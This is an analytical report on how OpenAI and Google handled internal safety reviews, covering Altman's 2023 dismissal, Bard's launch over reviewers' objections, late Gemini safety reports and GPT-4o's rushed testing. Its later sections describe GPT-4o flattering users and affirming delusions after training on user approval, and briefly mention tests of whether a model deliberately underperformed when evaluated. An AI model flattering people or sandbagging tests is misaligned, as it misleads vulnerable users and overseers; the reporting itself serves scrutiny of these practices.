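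The doubts went beyond the DSB. According to thezvi, Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony needs some caution, but here it matches Hagey's reporting. The directors also learned late that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. He said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

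In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised Anthropic. Hagey reported that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, and that McCauley had not said this. Thezvi considers this the worst of Altman's alleged lies, because it would have changed who was supervising him. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that at one point he had supported removing Toner.

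Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became possible after several directors left for unrelated reasons. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his future "disappear".

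Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, so much of the written case against Altman depended on one executive. Sutskever said it did not occur to him to check her account with the other people it named. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had.

### Whether safety was the reason

The testimony gives only limited support to the view, common in public discussion at the time, that the dismissal was a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. According to Peters, Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She complained that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. Thezvi, who worries a great deal about AI risk and thinks the board was right to dismiss Altman, also attributes the decision to ordinary misconduct by a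 chief executive.

OpenAI's own inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the motive. After Altman's return, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too far removed from the process to judge its integrity.

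Safety still mattered indirectly to the decision. McCauley testified that the directors had growing doubts about whether they were really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors could not examine a model themselves. They relied on Altman to tell them whether the DSB had approved it, and on two or three occasions they had found, or heard from colleagues, that his account was incomplete or wrong. A director could therefore consider GPT-4 Turbo safe and still conclude that the board had to dismiss Altman.

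### Dismissal and return

The board announced on 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. According to thezvi, the directors did not explain the decision even to Murati, although they were counting on her support. He writes that they kept quiet largely to protect her as a source.

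Murati soon pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that she wanted Altman to stay and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to Fortune (2026), Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". Her change of position puzzled directors and reporters. Field (2026) wrote in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's evidence mostly served to "confuse her own story". Her position may be less contradictory than it looks, since someone can want a board to know about her boss's behaviour without wanting it to dismiss him on a Friday afternoon with no plan for the following week.

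OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and he remembered her putting it even more bluntly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

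That weekend the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were enthusiastic on a call but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He strongly opposed the merger, while the other directors were more open to it.

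On Monday 20 November, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, so it is weak evidence of what the two men said.

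Signing the letter did not always mean trusting Altman. Campbell signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to Sarkariforms. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI together. She also told the jury that xAI, the plaintiff's company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. After the reversal, she worried that the incoming directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

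The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive but did not initially rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business had the legal power to remove Altman, and they used it. Microsoft had no seat on the board, investors in the business had no vote on who ran the nonprofit, and no shareholder, court or regulator overruled the directors. They agreed to reinstate Altman because they could not keep the company working without him.

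The board's power over Altman was limited mainly because OpenAI's staff, its most valuable asset, could leave. At most companies, a threat by nearly all staff to resign would be hard to believe, because few rivals could hire them all at once. Microsoft could, and it already supplied the computing power that OpenAI used to train and run its models. Its offer meant that Altman and his colleagues could continue much the same work outside the nonprofit's control. The directors risked keeping their authority over OpenAI but losing the ability to supervise the people building the models.

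Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. The board was asking employees to accept a possible loss for reasons it would not explain. Campbell's reasons show that it would be unfair to assume everyone signed for money, and Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own stake. Several investors also pressed for Altman's return.

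The board's silence made the situation much worse. Sutskever had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way". In hindsight, he thought the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A prepared board might have secured Murati's agreement and warned Microsoft well before acting, and it would have had examples ready for the staff. Thezvi believes that OpenAI could easily have continued under a different chief executive if events had gone differently. He may be right, but such preparation would have been difficult to hide from Altman, and the directors moved so fast because they wanted secrecy.

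Thezvi argues that Altman was willing to let OpenAI collapse and the directors were not. The claim about Altman is a judgement about his intentions, and he may simply have expected the board to give in. The outcome fits the claim about the directors. Toner's remark to the executives suggests that at least one director had considered accepting a collapse, but such a threat works only if the rest of the board will carry it out.

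Altman's reinstatement therefore weakened the board's control over releases, even though neither dispute about the DSB had ended in a formal override. Removing the chief executive was the directors' strongest response to being misled, and staff had now seen it fail. The power to delay a single model may be easier to use, because it does not threaten everyone's job and shares at once. Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had asked for such a delay.

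### What the jury decided

The jury in Musk's case found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026. Its nine members took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). The limit was three years, and the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the jury's finding, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed the case.

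Musk had accused OpenAI and its co-founders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The jurors found that he had filed both claims too late, so they did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also did not decide whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him, as OpenAI had argued.

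The DSB came up as evidence in the case, but neither claim required the jury to decide whether Altman had lied about it, so even a verdict on the merits might have left that question unresolved. The jurors could have found for OpenAI because Musk had waited too long to sue, whether or not they believed Murati's deposition.

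## Google's launch of Bard in 2023

Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 21 March 2023. Earlier that month, two Google reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and their manager reportedly removed the recommendation from their report. Google's reviewers did examine Bard before its release, whereas OpenAI's disputes were about whether a model had to go to the reviewers at all.

Most of the evidence comes from two news investigations published in April 2023. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google employees and read internal documents for an article that Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The New York Times relied on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft for an article that appears in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Many of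 these people are unnamed, but Jen Gennai, the manager who handled the reviewers' report, answered both outlets on the record.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times. The company also had commercial reasons for caution. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told employees that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small startup if its chatbot gave wrong answers, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

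Google's Responsible Innovation group, which Gennai directed, was supposed to uphold the company's published AI principles. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google's cloud business. Research on sensitive subjects such as biometrics or children had to go through Gennai's team, but other projects didn't necessarily get a review. Google also had an Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of research and safety executives.

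After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red". They brought founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin back to help (Slashdot, *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, 2023). An internal presentation described a fast-track review process called the "Green Lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the review council that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Gennai attended the meeting and later described it to her staff, in a recording that the Times reviewed. She recalled Walker telling the executives, "This is the company priority", then asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

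Gennai was also preparing her own team for compromises. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. At a meeting in December, she said that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Bloomberg. She presented the lower figure as a way to release products faster, and Bloomberg mentioned no new evidence that bias mattered less than Google had thought, though it is reasonable to demand more on child safety than on bias.

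### The reviewers' recommendation

Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee posted a message headed "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

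Bloomberg presumably chose the most striking comments, and companies run internal tests to collect complaints. The view of the two reviewers on Gennai's team carries more weight because assessing products was their job. In March, they submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the reviewers believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards.

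The same people said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she "overruled" the evaluation. Gennai told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

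She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and "escalated the resulting analysis" to senior leaders from product, research and business. The leaders "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

These accounts are partly compatible. Gennai could have lengthened the list of risks while rating some of them as less severe. In her reply to the Times, she explained why a recommendation to block didn't belong in the document, but did not deny removing one. The main uncertainty, which neither newspaper resolved, is whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. They may have knowingly overridden the recommendation, or they may have seen only the edited document and approved Bard without knowing that anyone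 had tried to block it.

Google announced Bard in early February, about six weeks before the launch and before the reviewers submitted their evaluation. The announcement also made it harder to decide against launching, because by March Google's leaders would have had to back out publicly while Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was already available. The newspapers do not report how many days the reviewers had, so it is unclear whether Google shortened the testing or rejected the result.

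Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Some employees agreed that the checks on its new AI products had been sufficient and considered Bard safer than competing chatbots. Others who worked on ethics said that speaking up had become futile and that managers had told safety staff not to obstruct or try to kill the generative AI tools.

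### What the "experiment" label changed

An experiment can reasonably be held to a lower standard than a finished product, because employees can't anticipate everything the public will ask a chatbot, and a small release can expose its faults before they affect many people. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the objections changed the form of the launch but did not prevent it.

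The label came with practical limits. Google used a waiting list, restricted how much each person could interact with Bard, and kept the chatbot on a separate site from its search engine, according to Fortune (2023). A waiting list reduces the number of people a mistake can reach. Interaction limits help with chatbots that behave strangely in long conversations, as Microsoft's had. They do little for someone who asks one question about scuba diving and believes a wrong answer, so Google depended mainly on its guardrails and disclaimers for that risk.

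Google quickly loosened the limits. In April, it added coding help in more than 20 programming languages. At its developer conference in May, less than two months after the launch, it announced an expansion to 180 countries, according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. The expansion excluded the European Union. Google also switched Bard to a new underlying model, PaLM 2, so the March evaluation no longer described the system most people would use.

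A company can reasonably set a low standard for approving a small trial and widen access if the trial goes well, but someone then has to decide whether it did. Otherwise, a product approved only for a small test can reach most of the world. The newspapers published their investigations before the May expansion, so their reporting doesn't show whether Google reviewed Bard again for it.

Gennai's use of the label is harder to defend. An experiment can be too dangerous to run, and the people who assessed its risks are well placed to say so. Under the rule she described, they could list the risks but not say whether they were acceptable. That judgement went to a group that included product and business leaders, who had the most to lose from a delay. Employees had told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of products called "experiments", and the label also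 limited what reviewers could say inside the company.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google used the label again on 25 March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. In 2023, it had publicly promised the White House that it would publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming".

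The next day, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the release was "experimental". She said Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, and would publish the model card with the production version. But days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. According to TIME, the company wrote on X that "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

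The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days after the model's release and was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch, but thought it also possible that the tests were complete and Google had a new policy of withholding results until every user had access.

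On 28 April, Google published a 17-page document on specific evaluations, in which it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google had therefore probably done serious testing at some point, but a document published that late can't show how much of it came before the launch.

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of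 trust’*).

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through "rigorous safety checks", including some by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute's results therefore could not have affected the decision to launch, though the institute could still find problems for Google to fix.

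PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* treats the breach as established. PauseAI campaigns to halt advanced AI development, but its case rests on dates that Google has not disputed. The word "violation" is more debatable because the pledges, as Nolan and Kahn quote them, set no deadline for publishing. Google could therefore argue that an experimental release did not yet require a report. OpenAI also published late, taking 22 days to issue a safety report for its Deep Research tool.

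### Faster releases in 2026

By 2026, Google was releasing some models much faster. On 2 September it launched Gemini 3.8 Flash, the fourth of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, while repeatedly delaying its flagship Pro model, according to Shao (2026). The delays show that Google could hold back an important model, but they are weak evidence of careful safety review because poor performance can also delay a model.

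Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the staged release began with trusted cybersecurity defenders, and that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would be next. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting access.

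Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, with separate sections on independent testing for each kind of misuse. Another section covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. An accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared two hours after Google announced wider access. By the parliamentarians' definition of deployment, Google had gone from publishing three weeks late to publishing on the day. It also had less freedom to publish late than in 2025, because California's SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model.

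*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another model on 18 November, seven weeks after the first post about Argon, and advertised frontier-level performance at a lower cost.

Google's public reporting on its flagship model became much fuller as its releases sped up, which counts against a simple claim that faster releases have meant less thorough review. But the length of a report does not show how long testers had with the final model, or whether anyone recommended a delay. The Bard reviewers' objection became public only because employees talked to journalists. At Google DeepMind, internal councils still decide whether the safety case for a high-risk model is good enough.

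The Argon report is also weaker evidence about Neon. A cheaper model closely based on one that testers already know may need less testing. In 2025, Google said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". If Google applied that policy to Gemini 4, much of the public evidence that Neon is safe could come from tests of Argon. But Bankston warned that versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

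## GPT-4o: a week of testing in 2024 and a tester warning set aside in 2025

OpenAI staff completed their tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week. The company launched the model on 13 May 2024. The model caused another dispute in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that flattered users excessively. Some of the company's testers had felt that the new version was off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

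GPT-4o handles text, images and sound. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, and several lawsuits blame it for suicides and other deaths.

### The launch of May 2024

The Washington Post published the fullest account of the launch two months later. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet it. The tests were new, because GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December. Testers completed the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees.

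OpenAI also invited staff to a launch party before the testing had started. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The party proves little, though it is the detail most often repeated, because companies book parties for products they expect to finish on time, and many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. They were dismayed that OpenAI seemed to treat its new protocol as an afterthought.

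A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account. He said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he conceded that the timing was "squeezed". He had seen in April that the schedule would be tight and had spoken to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

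The team then held practice runs so it could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Lindsey Held, speaking for OpenAI, denied that the company had cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work, and would allow more time in future. The representative said the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

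Both sides therefore agree that the launch date came first and the tests had to fit it, so this is a clear case of compressed testing. They disagree about whether the week was enough. The representative knew what the tests involved, but he was also defending his own team's work. The critics did not name a test the team skipped or a danger it missed.

The fallback plan deserves more credit than it usually gets. A reviewer who must either approve a model or cancel the launch is under enormous pressure to approve it, and an already tested substitute makes it much easier to reject the final model. But the plan left the launch date fixed, and it could help only if the evaluators recognised a problem within days. The group reading their results was also short of time.

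The week of testing was also only part of the safety work on GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in an update on its safety practices that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks. Their work included earlier versions, and OpenAI used the weaknesses they found to design tests for later ones. But the public received the final version, which had the shortest testing for the most serious risks.

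At the time, OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" on the framework's risk scale until safeguards had brought the score back down, but testers could apply that rule only to dangers they had time to find.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, before GPT-4o launched, so he was describing earlier products. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and made a similar complaint.

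### From six months to a few days

OpenAI did not keep its promise of more time, if its testers are right. On 11 April 2025, after speaking to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had received "just days" to evaluate the company's newest models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025).

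One person testing OpenAI's o3 model shortly before its release said that testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important". The same person called the new approach "reckless" and, as quoted by Windows Central, "a recipe for disaster". Some testers had less than a week to do their work, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources blamed OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

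OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. A spokesperson later told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson pointed to the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published four days after the Financial Times story.

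Whether automation makes up for lost time depends on how much faster it makes the search. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any OpenAI model. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a particular flaw on every day they look, and that finding it takes them m days on average. The probability that they find it within t days is then

1 − exp(−t/m).

An average of 60 days roughly matches the two months that testers reportedly needed to find some of GPT-4's capabilities. The last column assumes that the model has five such flaws and that finding one does not help testers find another.

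| Average time to find a flaw | Time allowed | Chance of finding one flaw | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 7 days | 11% | Almost none |
| 60 days | 180 days | 95% | 77% |
| 6 days (automation makes the search ten times faster) | 7 days | 69% | 15% |

A tenfold improvement is a large gain, but testers could still do far less in one week than in six months. To match 180 days of work in one week, automation would have to make the search about 26 times faster.

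Testers don't find problems at a constant rate. They find the easy ones first, so a short test catches more easy problems and fewer difficult ones than the table suggests. A company can also add testers, and those who know the previous model start with some relevant knowledge. The six months spent testing GPT-4 is probably longer than a successor that works in much the same way would need.

A more basic limitation of automated testing is that it cannot find a flaw nobody has written a test for, however long it runs. A program can ask a model ten thousand questions about pathogens overnight, but only if someone has thought to ask about pathogens.

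OpenAI also reduced some of the evidence outsiders could use to judge its testing. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework but pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests take time, but they help show what a determined expert might get out of a model.

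The preparedness team had meanwhile lost two leaders in nine months. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare, which he described as a return to hands-on work, and OpenAI spread the team's work across several groups. Neither change shows that anyone wanted weaker tests, but together they left the people who had resolved not to repeat the GPT-4o launch with less continuous leadership than OpenAI's promise required.

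### How the April 2025 update reached the public

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, expecting the change to be fairly subtle. It had made several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launch, and it didn't publish a system card for each one.

People quickly noticed that ChatGPT was praising almost everything they wrote. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. It can be dangerous when someone is paranoid or suicidal, because the model may agree with them.

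OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what made the model sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, so the new signal rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

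OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. It ran automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and safety tests that mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company internally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

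Only the safety tests could normally block a launch. OpenAI also measured problems such as deception and made-up facts, but used those results mostly to track its progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines instructing models to avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### What the testers sensed and why the numbers won

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

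The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, was responsible for the vibe check. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to them because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a much vaguer warning in its post-mortem. It says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The difference matters because a manager is easier to excuse for overlooking a general unease than a correct diagnosis. The two versions could both be true. OpenAI admits that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the team may have talked about it on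 Slack without naming it in a formal test result. If so, the decision-makers could have learned what the testers meant by asking them.

OpenAI released the 2025 GPT-4o update on the basis of good test results, despite the negative impressions of a few experts. A week after the release, it called that decision "the wrong call". The decision was easier to make at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the experts could not say how large the problem was, while the A/B test included real users. Experts on tone also sometimes disagree with the public, and a company that cancelled every update one of them disliked would release few updates.

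But the numbers were much weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well because of that flaw. The automated tests could not correct the error because none of them measured sycophancy. The vibe check was the only part of the review that could have revealed the problem, and it was also the easiest to dismiss as a matter of taste.

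How often people returned to ChatGPT was also a commercial measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023 and that some colleagues found this controversial. By April 2025, when he was overseeing the update, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice, saying people return when a product is useful to them.

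She is right about most people, but OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with this measure. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. But its results mean that a rise in daily use can include people who are doing badly, and an A/B test that counts returning users as a success doesn't separate those people from the rest.

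Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a fixed launch date for HH or say how long the testers had with it. The pressure in this case seems to have come from the desire for growth. The company heard the testers' concern, but the testers could only advise, and nobody has publicly named the person who made the final decision.

### The rollback

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a quick response for a product with 500 million weekly users, the figure given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it shows the value of being able to reverse a release. Uber had no such option after its crash, and a developer cannot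 recall model weights it has published.

OpenAI told the public that it had returned to a version with "more balanced responses". The restored version, a March update that staff called GG, was more balanced than HH, but it was still sycophantic, and it served hundreds of millions of users. Sam Altman complained on X that recent updates, not only HH, had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going further back, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

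The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases are a selection of the worst, and some of the people may have become ill anyway. OpenAI had little means of finding out, because at the time it searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

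### The new rule on behaviour

OpenAI promised in its post-mortem to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (confidently stating things that are false), deception, unreliability and personality. Someone must now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to block its release.

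OpenAI added a test for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are sensible, and the announcements give outsiders a way to notice when OpenAI has changed a model.

Under the rule, however, management still has to decide whether a qualitative signal is strong enough to stop a release that users appear to want. OpenAI did not give the Model Behavior team a veto or say who would approve a model's behaviour. The rule is also not part of the Preparedness Framework, so that framework's procedures for documenting decisions may not apply to it. OpenAI did block and delay models of its own in 2026, but because of different dangers.

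OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less flattering. Researchers at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI then analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people.

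Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Six months after usage figures had helped to mislead the company about HH, staff were again working to a usage target, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its new rule.

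### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Seven other parties filed suits in November, according to PolitiFact. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI faced dozens of private cases by October 2026.

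Florida made the most specific claims about the shortened tests when it became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model, and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before that release. It also alleges that OpenAI replaced the necessary months of testing with one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time.

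That would be an override by the chief executive himself, which nobody had described in the Washington Post's article. Florida cites no source for it, or for the claim that OpenAI moved the date. The state pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but does not know first-hand. Much of the rest of its account of the launch, including the remark about the party, comes from press reports. The dates fit the claim about Google, whose developer conference opened on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI's launch. But OpenAI could have timed the launch to upstage Google even if Altman never received a request for more time.

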